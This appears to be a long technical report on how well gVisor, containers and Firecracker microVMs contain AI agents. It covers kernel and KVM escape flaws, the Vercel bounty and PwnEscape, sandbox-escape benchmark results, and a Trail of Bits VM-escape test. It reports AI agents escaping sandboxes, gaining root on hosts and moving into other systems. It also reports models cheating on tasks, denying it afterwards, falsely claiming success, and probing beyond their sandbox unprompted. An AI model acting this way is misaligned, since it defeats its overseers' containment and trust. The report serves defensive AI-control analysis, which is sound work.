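Models can already compare gVisor's Sentry with Linux in detail. Engineers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, used AI agents to read logs and source code and explain why programs behaved differently in gVisor than on Linux. This led to more than ten fixes in the main version of gVisor. Most were for compatibility bugs, which are easier to find than a flaw that gives control of the Sentry, but an attacker would start with much the same kind of reading.

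gVisor's design removes the most common route out of a container, a single flaw in a host kernel call, and its success against Fragnesia is evidence that this works in practice. The record is short, though, and doesn't show how hard it would be for a capable model to find a flaw in the Sentry, which is what a model would try next.

### What interposition costs in speed

Computation runs at nearly full speed in gVisor because the program's instructions go straight to the processor. System calls are slower because the platform has to stop the program, switch to the Sentry and switch back, so file and network work slows down most. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) calls system-call interception one of the most fundamental performance challenges of the design.

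Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, found the overhead acceptable for most of its services. In an account published by gVisor (2021), its engineers reported that most applications made fewer than 200,000 system calls a second and spent 2 to 3 percent of their time on the switch. Requests that needed many database accesses or passed through a long chain of services slowed noticeably because the small delays added up.

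Compiling software is closer to what a coding agent does. Perot timed a build of Abseil, a C++ library, to measure how much delay the Sentry's own seccomp filter caused. The filter's checks took at most 3.4 seconds, about 3.6 percent of the total build time and about 15 percent of gVisor's overhead. These figures imply that the build took about 94 seconds in gVisor and 72 without it, so gVisor made the build take roughly a third longer.

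That measurement predates improvements that made the filter's program more than four times smaller. It also shows that the second layer adds little overhead. An operator who weakened the filter to speed up gVisor would gain a few percent at most, and would lose the main protection against a compromised Sentry.

A slower build may hardly affect an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a language model. The slowdown matters more to someone who runs large numbers of builds and tests, because they need more machines for the same work.

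### Agents at scale

Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The sandboxes have to run almost any software project, and if gVisor makes a correct program fail, the model learns from a wrong result. The engineers therefore needed to know how often such failures would occur.

*Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes 74,379 comparisons of the same test case run in gVisor and in an ordinary container. The table shows the share that passed in all ten datasets combined and in four of them.

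| Dataset | Cases | Ordinary container | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 1,632 | 70.16% | 72.49% | 73.16% |
| terminal-bench2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |

The fixes raised gVisor's pass rate by 1.7 percentage points, or about 1,300 cases. Many of these failures came from a few projects, so one fix could repair hundreds of cases. gVisor finished 0.13 points ahead of the ordinary container, but this shouldn't be taken as an advantage, because unreliable tests and differences in the test environment can evidently change the results by more than that. On Multi-SWE-bench, for example, gVisor's pass rate was 3 points higher than the ordinary container's, even though gVisor is designed only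 to behave like Linux.

Some problems remain despite the near-equal totals. On terminal-bench2, two of the 89 cases that passed in an ordinary container still failed in gVisor. The engineers measured the improvement on the same datasets that had revealed the bugs, so an agent working on unfamiliar projects may run into other bugs.

Some differences caused trouble without making a program give a wrong answer. A bug in the Sentry made a common terminal program use 96.6 percent of a processor core in each agent's container while doing nothing useful. Under Linux, the program used almost none. One build failed often in gVisor, but it also failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container, because two of its steps interfered with each other. gVisor's slower system calls made this interference more likely.

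Compatibility is a much smaller obstacle for gVisor than for a tight seccomp filter. Tencent's engineers chose gVisor partly because it works with their existing container software and runs inside ordinary virtual machines. They considered microVMs more expensive because they would have needed dedicated physical servers.

Tan and colleagues tested whether programs ran correctly but did not test whether a model could escape. Running millions of sandboxes a day is strong evidence that gVisor is practical for coding agents. It would be strong evidence of containment only if the models had tried to escape and Tencent could have noticed.

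## How far do microVMs reduce the risk?

gVisor imitates a Linux kernel, whereas a microVM runs a real one and relies on the processor to keep it away from the host. Vercel (2026), a cloud company that sells microVM sandboxes, calls them the standard way to run untrusted code for agents. Abdulhussein (2026), in *Inside Replit’s New Sandbox Engine, Part 1*, describes how the coding platform Replit rebuilt its sandboxes on microVMs for hundreds of millions of projects. Replit published this in November 2026, a month after news broke of a serious escape from Vercel's sandboxes.

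### How the processor separates guest and host

Only a kernel may use a processor's most powerful instructions, such as those that decide which memory a program can access. Running a second kernel as an ordinary program is therefore awkward, and early virtual machines needed complex software to do it. Since the mid-2000s, Intel and AMD processors have had a guest mode, in which a second kernel has its usual powers, but only over its own virtual machine.

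Every memory address the guest uses passes through a translation table that the host controls and the guest can't change. If no entry in the table leads to the monitor's memory, no address the guest uses will reach it.

The processor leaves guest mode when the guest accesses a virtual device, runs one of a few special instructions or touches memory that the host has not yet supplied. During this switch, called a VM exit, the processor saves the guest's state and transfers control to KVM in the host kernel. KVM handles simple cases itself and passes most device requests to the monitor, and then the guest resumes. A timer can also force an exit, so the guest can't run indefinitely without one.

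A system call inside the guest normally doesn't cause an exit to the host, so the model can make any call with any arguments without involving the host kernel. Most of the 948 flaws that OpenAI's agents found would give a model control of only its own virtual machine.

Copy Fail's changes to the page cache, for example, could spread between containers but not between microVMs, because each microVM has its own page cache. E2B says in *Not affected by Copy Fail* that the flaw did not affect its Firecracker sandboxes. E2B sells these sandboxes and so has an interest in saying this, but the claim follows from the microVM design. A program could still have used the flaw to become root inside its own guest.

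### What the guest can still reach

KVM is the most dangerous remaining component because it runs in the host kernel with full privileges. It handles every exit, manages the translation tables and delivers virtual interrupts, which notify a guest that a device needs attention. An attacker who can use a flaw in KVM to run code controls the host immediately.

The monitor is an ordinary program on the host. To use a virtual disk, the guest writes a request into memory that it shares with the monitor, and the monitor reads the request and carries it out. A hostile guest can write anything to that memory, including requests that a normal driver would never produce.

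The host kernel also does work for the guest after the monitor has finished with a request. A disk write passes through the host's file system code, and a network packet through its network code. This part of the attack surface is easy to overlook because it belongs to neither KVM nor the monitor. The guest also shares the physical processor with the host, and this sharing can leak information through side channels.

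### What Firecracker leaves out

QEMU, the best-known monitor, emulates dozens of devices, including graphics cards, sound cards and USB controllers, so that it can run almost any operating system. Amazon built Firecracker to run only one kind of guest, a Linux server program. In 2020, according to Agache and colleagues, Firecracker emulated only a network card, a disk, a serial console and enough of a keyboard controller for the guest to restart. Its developers have added a few more since.

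Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of Rust, about 96 percent fewer than QEMU, which had more than 1.4 million lines of mostly C code. But both monitors depend on KVM, which Agache and colleagues put at another 120,000 lines. With KVM included, the total falls from about 1.52 million lines to 170,000, a reduction of 89 percent. Both percentages somewhat overstate Firecracker's advantage, because much of QEMU's code is for hardware that a given virtual machine doesn't use.

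The designers also gave the guest a virtual disk instead of a shared folder on the host. File systems are large and complicated, and a shared folder would let the guest send requests directly to the host's file system. With a virtual disk, the guest kernel runs its own file system and the host only has to read and write numbered blocks.

A tool called the jailer starts each monitor. antiTree's *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (2026) explains that the jailer runs as root while it prepares a restricted file tree, namespaces, resource limits and an unprivileged user identity. It then drops its privileges and starts Firecracker, so no privileged helper remains next to the virtual machine. Firecracker adds a strict seccomp filter, like the one around gVisor's Sentry.

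antiTree asks what an attacker who has taken over the monitor could do next. In the intended design, the attacker could misuse the guest's own disk file and network connection, which the monitor already holds, but would need another flaw to go further.

### What a microVM costs

Agache and colleagues reported that Firecracker could begin running the customer's code within 125 milliseconds of starting a machine and start up to 150 machines a second on one host. Each machine used less than 5 MB of memory beyond what was assigned to the guest. A coding agent often waits longer than 125 milliseconds for its model to reply, so start-up time is rarely a good reason to choose a container over a microVM.

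Access to the right hardware is a larger expense. Vercel runs its microVMs on whole physical servers that it rents from Amazon, and Tencent's engineers chose gVisor partly to avoid doing that. An operator can instead run microVMs inside a rented virtual machine if the cloud provider allows nested virtualization, which lets a guest run virtual machines of its own. This is cheaper, but the provider has to expose a part of KVM with a poor security record.

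### The escape record

The table lists a selection of notable flaws in QEMU, VMware, KVM and Firecracker.

| Public since | Flaw | Component at fault | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full-size monitors** | | | |
| May 2015 | VENOM (CVE-2015-3456) | QEMU's virtual floppy disk drive | Memory corruption in the monitor, with a possible escape |
| August 2020 | CVE-2020-14364 | QEMU's USB emulation | Memory corruption in the monitor, with a possible escape |
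| March 2025 | Three VMware flaws | VMware's monitor and ESXi's kernel | Escape when combined; attackers had already used them |
| May 2026 | Pwn2Own entry | VMware ESXi | Code execution across customers |
| **KVM** | | | |
| June 2021 | CVE-2021-29657 | Nested virtualization on AMD | Escape |
| June 2026 | ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) | Virtual interrupt controller on Arm | Escape |
| July 2026 | Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) | Memory translation on Intel and AMD | Escape, or a crash of the host |
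| November 2026 | CVE-2026-99312 | Nested virtualization on AMD | Access to host memory |
| **Firecracker** | | | |
| 2019 | CVE-2019-18960 | Virtual socket device | Memory corruption in the monitor |
| 2020 | CVE-2020-16843 | Virtual network card | The guest's network could freeze |
| 2020 | CVE-2020-27174 | Serial console | Excessive memory use on the host |
| 2026 | Jailer flaw | Set-up tool on Arm | Unsafe file handling while running as root |

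### Full-size monitors

VENOM, a 2015 vulnerability in QEMU's virtual floppy disk drive, is probably the best argument for Firecracker's design, which omits the drive. Hardly any server in 2015 needed one, but QEMU's faulty code could stay active even after an administrator had disabled the drive.

The VMware attacks disclosed in March 2025 show a restricted monitor failing in practice. ESXi, VMware's server hypervisor, does not use Linux, but it also confines the process that emulates each guest's devices. Attackers needed one flaw to take over that process and another to get from there into ESXi's kernel, and they had both before VMware had fixed either.

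*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports on the final day of a contest that pays for previously unknown flaws. Nguyen Hoang Thach of STAR Labs won $200,000 for using a memory corruption flaw to break ESXi and run code across the boundary between customers. Another competitor's ESXi exploit did not work within the time allowed. Nguyen had also been the first person to exploit ESXi at the contest, a year earlier, so a skilled specialist was able to exploit it twice in two years.

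The payouts give a rough idea of how much harder these flaws are to find. At the same event, Hyunwoo Kim won $5,000 for combining two flaws to become root on Red Hat Linux. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that Google paid $250,000 two months later for Januscape, a KVM escape that Kim had found. The 50-fold gap exaggerates the difference in difficulty, since Kim's contest prize was for a fourth-round entry and later rounds pay less. By 2023, Google's average payment for a container escape through a kernel flaw was about $43,000, roughly a sixth of the Januscape reward. Payouts also depend on how much the buyer has at stake, which is a great deal for cloud companies that rely on KVM.

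### KVM itself

A flaw in KVM affects every monitor, however small, that exposes the faulty feature. For years the best-known public case was a 2021 flaw on AMD processors, which could be exploited without a flaw in QEMU. In 2026 researchers published several more within six months. nobell.fr's *Januscape* describes ITScape as the first escape from KVM on Arm processors.

Januscape came a month later, in code dating from 2010. Before processors had a translation table for guests, KVM worked out the combined translations in software, a technique called shadow paging. Most guests no longer need it, but KVM still uses it for nested virtualization.

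University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* says the attack requires root inside the guest and nested virtualization exposed by the host. A coding agent often has root in its guest but rarely needs to run virtual machines. Turning nested virtualization off therefore disrupts little of the agent's work, and operators who had done so before July 2026 were protected before anyone knew about the flaw.

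Operators who had left nested virtualization on had little time to react. Developers released fixed stable kernels on July 4, and the flaw became public with an exploit on July 6, according to Cozystack's *Security Advisory* (2026). Talos Linux, a system for running Kubernetes, had no patched version yet. Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) says the only option for Talos operators that day was to turn nested virtualization off. It also describes CVE-2026-46113, a closely related flaw in the same shadow-paging code that allowed an escape too.

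Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available* says the published exploit crashed the host, which is less than some descriptions imply. The notice also mentions reports that a full exploit existed. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known use in real attacks at the time.

In November, nested virtualization again put hosts at risk. According to KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312*, a guest running its own hypervisor on an AMD server could reach the host's memory. Fixed kernels existed, but Debian's stable releases still lacked the fix on November 21. Turning off nested virtualization protected unpatched machines.

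Of the five KVM flaws from 2021 and 2026 described here, only ITScape was clearly unrelated to nested virtualization or to the old code that supports it. This is good evidence for reducing the attack surface inside KVM, where an operator can remove a risky feature without rewriting anything. A fuzzing report with no new bugs can mean little, since syzbot's July 2026 report listed none for KVM in the month Januscape became public.

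### Firecracker's own flaws

None of the Firecracker flaws in the table led to a publicly demonstrated escape. The 2020 flaws affected availability. The 2019 flaw was potentially more serious because it corrupted memory in the monitor, which Rust normally prevents. Anthropic's Mythos Preview later found a comparable flaw in another monitor written in a memory-safe language. An attacker who exploited the 2019 flaw would still have faced the restrictions around the Firecracker process.

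The 2026 flaw was in the jailer, the tool that sets up those restrictions. The jailer mishandled files while it briefly ran as root. antiTree says the flaw affected only Arm machines, because Firecracker's developers had left the relevant code out of the versions for other processors. The runc and containerd flaws were also in software that runs with high privileges to prepare a sandbox, so operators should treat such tools as part of the attack surface even if they run only briefly.

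Firecracker also did better than QEMU in a September 2026 test described in *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* (Antipov, 2026). An AI agent found ways out of a QEMU and KVM setup but could not complete an escape from Firecracker. By then, Vercel had already received a report that would change this assessment.

### Vercel's million-dollar challenge

On August 18, 2026, Vercel invited researchers to break out of its sandbox. It set aside up to $1 million for two weeks of attacks and offered up to $50,000 per report for flaws that let an attacker read or change another customer's data.

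Vercel's sandbox runs each customer's code in a Linux container, inside its own Firecracker microVM on a physical Amazon server. A firewall on the host checks outgoing connections and can add passwords to requests, so the passwords never enter the microVM. Vercel assumes that the customer's code is hostile, has root in the container and fully controls the guest kernel. This is close to AI control's pessimistic assumption about a model.

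Vercel treats the container as a convenience for developers and the microVM as the security boundary, so it did not pay for container escapes that reached only the guest. It also did not pay for flaws that researchers found by reading code but did not demonstrate on a running sandbox. Attacks on the firewall were eligible, because a model that can send data to the wrong place can do harm without reaching the host.

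Before the challenge, Vercel's chief technology officer had used an open-weight model without safeguards to attack the sandbox. The model mapped the guest kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas and wrote a fuzzer, but it did not escape. The human researchers in the challenge had at least as many resources as the model.

In *PwnEscape*, Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai reports that the final tally contained one critical finding. He and his colleagues made that finding, and they saw the first sign of it within three days. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as their main reasoning engine, while people directed the work and checked the results. Antipov reports that Yibelo received the full $50,000.

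One critical finding in two weeks is a good result for a system under public attack, but it is weak evidence of how many flaws remain. Google had just paid five times Vercel's maximum for a KVM escape, so a researcher who had another one could have earned more elsewhere. A model that wants to leave its sandbox would use such an escape rather than save it for a larger payment.

### PwnEscape

The flaw that Vercel confirmed as a "KVM 0day" was in the host kernel's IPv4 networking code, which processes packets that guests send, rather than in KVM itself, according to AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026). The vulnerable code was about 18 years old, and every kernel AlmaLinux had ever shipped contained it. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, announced the confirmation on October 3, as Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports.

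Yibelo demonstrated on Vercel's live systems that code inside a sandbox could read the host's memory, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). The code could read about 32 bytes per packet for as long as it kept sending packets, so a million packets could extract about 32 MB. According to Vercel, none of the researchers in the challenge demonstrated access to customer data, but host memory could still have held something worth reading.

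A model that can read the host's memory has escaped under the definition used here. It doesn't need a command line on the host if it can read the passwords that its operator kept outside the sandbox.

The researchers produced the more severe effects in laboratory tests, on machines they had set up to match Vercel's. They could crash a host and every sandbox on it, and could run a program on the host as root. Yibelo stressed that he was not claiming to have run commands as root on any company's live systems. AlmaLinux noted in October that he had gained root on his own KVM and Firecracker machines but was withholding the full details.

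On November 8, OpenNET reported that pwn.ai had demonstrated an attack that used PwnEscape to leave a Firecracker virtual machine and run code as root on the host. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes the result as undercutting defense-in-depth sandboxing. The laboratory demonstration confirmed that a complete breakout was possible, but it did not show that anyone had taken control of a Vercel host.

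Operators who run Firecracker on an unpatched kernel should take the laboratory result almost as seriously as one from a live system. The researchers found no misconfiguration in Vercel's sandbox and considered it better protected than the industry norm, so careful setup alone would not have stopped an attacker. The attack might fail on a particular machine because kernels differ, but operators should not rely on that.

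The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, but by mid-October no one, including Vercel, had reported its use in a real attack. The fix adds a missing check in five places, but it took time to reach users. On October 16, the day after The Hacker News described the flaw, AlmaLinux had patched kernels only in its testing repository and was asking users to help test them. Vercel had protected its own customers earlier and, according to Yibelo, had warned other affected sandbox providers.

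### Why the monitor's size is the wrong number

PwnEscape would have worked even if Firecracker's developers had proved every line of their monitor correct. The monitor passes the guest's packets to the host's network, and the flaw was in the code that received them. The restrictions on the monitor's process did not prevent the attack either, because the faulty code ran in the host kernel.

Attackers are usually thought to need either a flaw in KVM to escape Firecracker, or a flaw in the monitor plus a second one to get past the monitor's restrictions. PwnEscape adds a third route, which needs only a single flaw in the ordinary host code that serves the guest's devices. There was a warning in 2019, when researchers found a serious flaw, CVE-2019-14835, in a part of the Linux kernel that speeds up networking for virtual machines. Firecracker doesn't use that part, which may have made the wider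 problem easier to ignore.

The monitor's line count leaves out the host kernel code that Firecracker also uses. In measurements by Anjali and colleagues, Firecracker used about one and a half times as many lines of the host kernel during ordinary tasks as the monitor itself contains. A hostile guest could probably reach more, because it can send packets that an ordinary guest never would.

A thorough search would cover KVM as well as the monitor, which at OpenAI's price per line would raise the cost from about $21,000 to about $73,000. PwnEscape shows that the search should also include some of the host's network and file system code, and an operator would have to decide how much.

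Even so, microVMs compare well with containers. Researchers published at least five escapes from KVM-based virtual machines in 2026, including PwnEscape, which appears to be the only one of the five that would have worked on an Intel server with nested virtualization turned off. In the same year, Google's bounty hunters demonstrated 26 privilege escalations in the hardened kernelCTF environment, and 21 of the exploits by OpenAI's agents also worked there. The true advantage may be smaller, because nobody has published a search for host flaws reachable from a guest on the scale of OpenAI's search for ordinary kernel flaws.

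Operators can reduce this part of the surface too. A microVM without a network card can't send the packets that PwnEscape needs, and many jobs, such as running tests on code that is already installed, don't need a connection. For jobs that do, the host could process the guest's packets in an unprivileged program before they reach the host kernel, much as gVisor's Sentry does with its own network stack. This would slow the network and add another program to attack, but a flaw in that program would not immediately give the attacker control of the host kernel.

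## What have AI models achieved against sandboxes?

Past flaws in kernels, gVisor and microVMs show the kinds of flaws a model might exploit. The risk also depends on how likely a model is to find a flaw and use it before someone fixes it. In 2026 researchers began to measure this directly by putting models into sandboxes and telling them to escape. Some models also tried to escape without being told to.

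### Eighteen containers with planted flaws

The AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes SandboxEscapeBench as the first benchmark to test systematically whether agents can break out. Marchand and colleagues at the institute and the University of Oxford created it.

Each of its 18 tasks is a container with a planted weakness that has a known exploit. In eight tasks, the weakness is in the software that runs containers or in that software's settings, such as giving a container far too many privileges. Six tasks concern the kernel, including flaws of the same kinds as Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe, and four concern Kubernetes. The researchers wrote a working solution for every task, so they know each escape is possible.

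An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long they would take a security professional with experience of container escapes, and two other experts largely agreed with the ratings. A task at level 1 or 2 would take such a person less than half an hour. Each model made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the first models tested, usually escaped at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, each succeeded in 40 percent of attempts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 26 to 56 percent. No model succeeded at level 4 or 5. Most of the easy tasks involve container setup mistakes, so a careful operator could have found these results somewhat reassuring.

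They were out of date within two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in every task, including the hardest. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded. For the four later models, the shares are calculated from the number of failures that Marchand and colleagues report, assuming that each model made all 90 attempts.

| Model | Token limit per attempt | Attempts that escaped | Failures in which the sandbox had crashed |
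|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% | None |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% | None |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% | 15 of 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% | 20 of 31 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% | 19 of 30 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% | 14 of 14 |

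### How much of the gain came from the budget

The later models had 40 times as many tokens, so the table combines the effects of the model and the token budget. In the first set of tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Forty times the budget is a little over five doublings, so some of the later models' lead must come from the extra tokens. But the three models with the same budget as Mythos Preview failed more than twice as often, so the model clearly mattered too.

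Marchand and colleagues warn that a model's failure to escape within 100,000 tokens does not show that it can't exploit a particular flaw. An agent that works for months will use far more tokens than most tests allow, so an operator who relies on a test should compare the test's token budget with the planned deployment's.

The researchers also tested the models with hints about which weakness to look for. Below about 100,000 tokens, hints made both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 much faster, so finding the flaw was evidently a large part of the early work. With larger budgets, hints roughly doubled Opus's success on hard tasks but hardly changed GPT-5's. A published vulnerability works much like a hint, since a model that can see the kernel's version can look up which flaws that version has.

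### Crashes and refusals

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the model's own exploit left the sandbox unresponsive. Kernel exploits typically crashed the virtual machine around the container, while exploits against the container software crashed only the container. Marchand and colleagues count these attempts as failures because a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and stop the agent.

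Counting a crash as a successful defense is reasonable if someone investigates it. Many systems restart a failed container automatically, which gives the agent, or another copy of it, a new attempt. Mythos Preview crashed its sandbox in about one attempt in six and escaped in the rest. An operator who wants crashes to count as a defense has to treat each unexplained crash as a possible attack.

Some of the weaker scores may reflect a model's willingness more than its ability. GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but their transcripts show another possible reason. GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 tasks in its first response and used language resembling a refusal at some point in about 46 percent of its attempts. It also stopped working before its budget ran out in 92 percent of its failures,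 while Claude Opus 4.5 never stopped early.

A model trying to escape its sandbox wouldn't refuse the task, so a score lowered by refusals understates the risk for AI control. A model could also fail on purpose to look harmless. It can't fake a high score, because the benchmark counts only the correct secret string from the host. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 87 percent of its failed attempts, but these claims didn't raise its score.

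### What planted flaws leave out

SandboxEscapeBench estimates the chance that a model escapes *if* the sandbox has an old, documented flaw. The risk for a real container is that estimate multiplied by the chance that the container has such a flaw. A well-configured container with a current kernel is unlikely to have the flaws that the benchmark plants. But OpenAI's agents found 948 exploitable flaws in a kernel that had no fixes for most of them, so the chance that a container has *some* usable flaw may be high. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can find flaws of that kind.

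It also leaves out hypervisor escapes, and nobody monitors the models. The lack of monitoring probably matters less for short attacks. Most successful attempts took fewer than 25 messages, so a monitor would often have had only a few steps to recognize and stop the attack. It would have had more time on the harder escapes, since over a tenth of Opus 4.5's successful attempts took more than 100 messages.

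Models have probably read published exploits for many of the planted flaws, so it's hard to separate skill from memory. A larger collection reduces the influence of a few famous cases. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses 898 real vulnerabilities to study whether agents can turn a vulnerability into a working attack. This covers only one step of an escape, because exploiting a program doesn't necessarily get an agent out of a sandbox.

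### What agents did while working on ExploitGym

OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure its models' abilities with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI reports that on July 9, 2026, an agent working on an ExploitGym task gained root in the virtual machine that held its sandbox. A second agent independently did the same that night, as part of the events that led to a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

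On July 19, agents noticed that their host machine had a recently published kernel vulnerability, CVE-2026-53362. They retrieved the public exploit and adapted it to that machine. They then used it to escape a container, gain root access on the host and move into connected systems.

The July 19 escape resembles a SandboxEscapeBench task with a hint, because the agents used a known flaw in a shared kernel and someone else had already written the exploit. But nobody had planted the flaw, and the machine belonged to a company with a security team and monitoring tools. The escape therefore shows that conditions like the benchmark's can occur in practice.

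The two escapes on July 9 are a real example of correlated sandbox failures, since both sandboxes presumably had the same weakness.

Monitoring led to OpenAI's response, but only after the agents had gained root access. The July 19 alert was for unusual activity with account permissions. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents that broke into OpenAI's internal systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors.

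On July 20, OpenAI began requiring a microVM for every workload in that research environment. It evidently no longer thought the previous arrangement was strong enough, although it changed the network rules at the same time.

### Three rounds against one virtual machine

A full virtual machine should be harder to escape than a container. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a test of one. An engineer at the firm had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, and told it to read a file on the host of a QEMU/KVM virtual machine. The host was the engineer's own development machine, which ran Debian 12, an older stable release.

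After each round, the engineer updated more of the host's software.

| Round | State of the host | What the agent used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kernel without recent fixes | Januscape, a known KVM flaw | The host locked up after about an hour |
| 2 | Newest Debian 12 kernel | Two flaws in a networking library, both fixed by its developers but not in Debian's package | Escape |
| 3 | QEMU and the library rebuilt from the latest source with few features | Three zero-days and a kernel flaw that Debian had not yet fixed | Escape after about 12 hours |

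Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but two is more accurate, because the attempt in round 1 stopped the host without giving the agent any access to it. Trail of Bits credits the agent with building its own exploit and says no public one existed. By other accounts, an exploit that crashed hosts had been public since early July, so this round adds little to what people already knew. The engineer had no doubt the agent would have succeeded with more work, which seems likely given what it did next.

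Round 2 shows the risk of relying on lists of known vulnerabilities. Only one of the two flaws in the networking library had a CVE number. The library's developers had fixed the other as an ordinary bug, so checking the installed package against public CVE records would have missed it. The agent read the source code changes and recognized that the bug was useful.

By round 3, the agent could no longer rely entirely on slow updates. It searched the source code of the kernel, QEMU and related libraries, tried several approaches that didn't work, and eventually combined four flaws. Patching still slowed the attack. The agent needed about an hour to make a serious attempt on the outdated host and about 12 hours to escape from the updated one. That delay could prevent an escape if the agent's session ends after an hour.

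The test conditions helped the agent. It ran outside the virtual machine and connected to it, so that the crashes the engineer expected would not interrupt the work. An agent inside would have lost its session each time the host locked up, and its operator would have had an obvious sign of trouble. In this test, the engineer restarted the machine and let the agent continue. The host also ran with protections against processor flaws turned off. The agent noticed this and tried to use those flaws to read the host's memory, but the method was too unreliable.

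Starting outside also meant the agent could have cheated by using its access to the host. Trail of Bits accepted this risk because an engineer could examine the final exploit. That check makes fake escapes unlikely, but it can't show how long the agent would have needed if it had started inside with less information about the host.

The agent's target was also much larger than a microVM. Both KVM flaws in round 3 involved shadow paging, as Januscape does, so turning off nested virtualization would probably have blocked this attack too, though the agent might then have found another.

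Smaller restrictions stopped some of the agent's other attempts. It found a serious memory error in QEMU's display code but couldn't use it, because the virtual machine ran without a display. AppArmor blocked an attack through the host's printing service by denying access to the necessary files. Both restrictions reduced the attack surface with almost no burden on the operator, but they didn't prevent the escape, because the agent needed only one working route.

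### How far one machine's result extends

A single success is weak evidence of how often an attack succeeds. If a model escapes in its only attempt, its true success rate could still be as low as 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Trail of Bits ran each round once, with different software each time, so its test can't establish a success rate.

For an operator, however, the rate matters less than it would in most experiments. The engineer's machine ran widely used software, and the agent was trying to build a reliable, reusable exploit. Such an exploit would probably work on other machines with the same versions and settings. Even a model that finds one in only 1 of 20 attempts is dangerous if an operator runs 20 copies and the successful copy can pass its method to the others. OpenAI's agents shared tools and findings with one another in July.

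SandboxEscapeBench's 90 attempts per model give a usable success rate, but for planted flaws that a good operator would have fixed. Trail of Bits showed that a model can also find and use flaws that nobody planted. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that a current cyber-capable model could exploit a container with a usable kernel flaw. It is still uncertain how long a model would take to find such a flaw in a particular, well-maintained sandbox, and whether someone would notice.

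### Attempts that nobody requested

SandboxEscapeBench and Trail of Bits told their models to escape, so their tests measure the chance that a model succeeds once it tries. That is the right measure for AI control, which assumes that a model may try without being told to. To estimate the total risk, an operator also needs to know how often models try.

The UK AI Security Institute has measured cheating, a broader category of behavior that it defines as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach a task's goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks attempted to cheat at least sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of test runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. When questioned afterward, the models often failed to admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

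An attempt to escape would normally count as out of scope, so these percentages are best read as upper limits on how often the models tried to escape in those tests. Much of the cheating may have been far less serious than an escape attempt. The models' task was also to attack something, which could make them more willing to attack other things. The same applies to the agents in OpenAI's July evaluations, whose task was to exploit software other than the software that contained them.

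Some evidence comes from tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI reports that a model built to work on one goal for a long time often kept trying when it met a restriction, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. Earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. One example came from an evaluation based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

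This kind of persistence also makes a coding agent useful. If a test fails because a file is missing, a good agent looks for another way to get the file. A sandbox restriction can look to the agent like the same kind of obstacle. Developers can train models to tell the difference, but an operator cannot reliably check that a model always will.

Unprompted attempts against sandboxes date back to at least 2024. Marchand and colleagues cite a case from that year in which OpenAI's o1, during a security challenge, found a misconfigured Docker interface on the evaluation host and used it to read protected files. A skilled administrator could have avoided that mistake, but by July 2026 agents were adapting kernel exploits.

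### Tests on Firecracker, hardened machines and gVisor

The Trail of Bits engineer also ran the agent against Firecracker. The agent locked up the host through kernel flaws that developers had already fixed, but it did not escape. Trail of Bits calls Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target" and says the agent might have succeeded with more time. Antipov's account of an agent that got out of QEMU but not Firecracker may describe the same test, so the two reports shouldn't count as separate evidence.

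A single failure is as weak statistically as a single success. At 95 percent confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as 95 percent. The crashes are also a bad sign because they show that the agent could trigger serious errors in the host kernel from inside the guest, although a fully patched host would not have had those particular flaws. The agent's failure still fits Firecracker's design, because much of the code that the agent had exploited in QEMU has no counterpart there.

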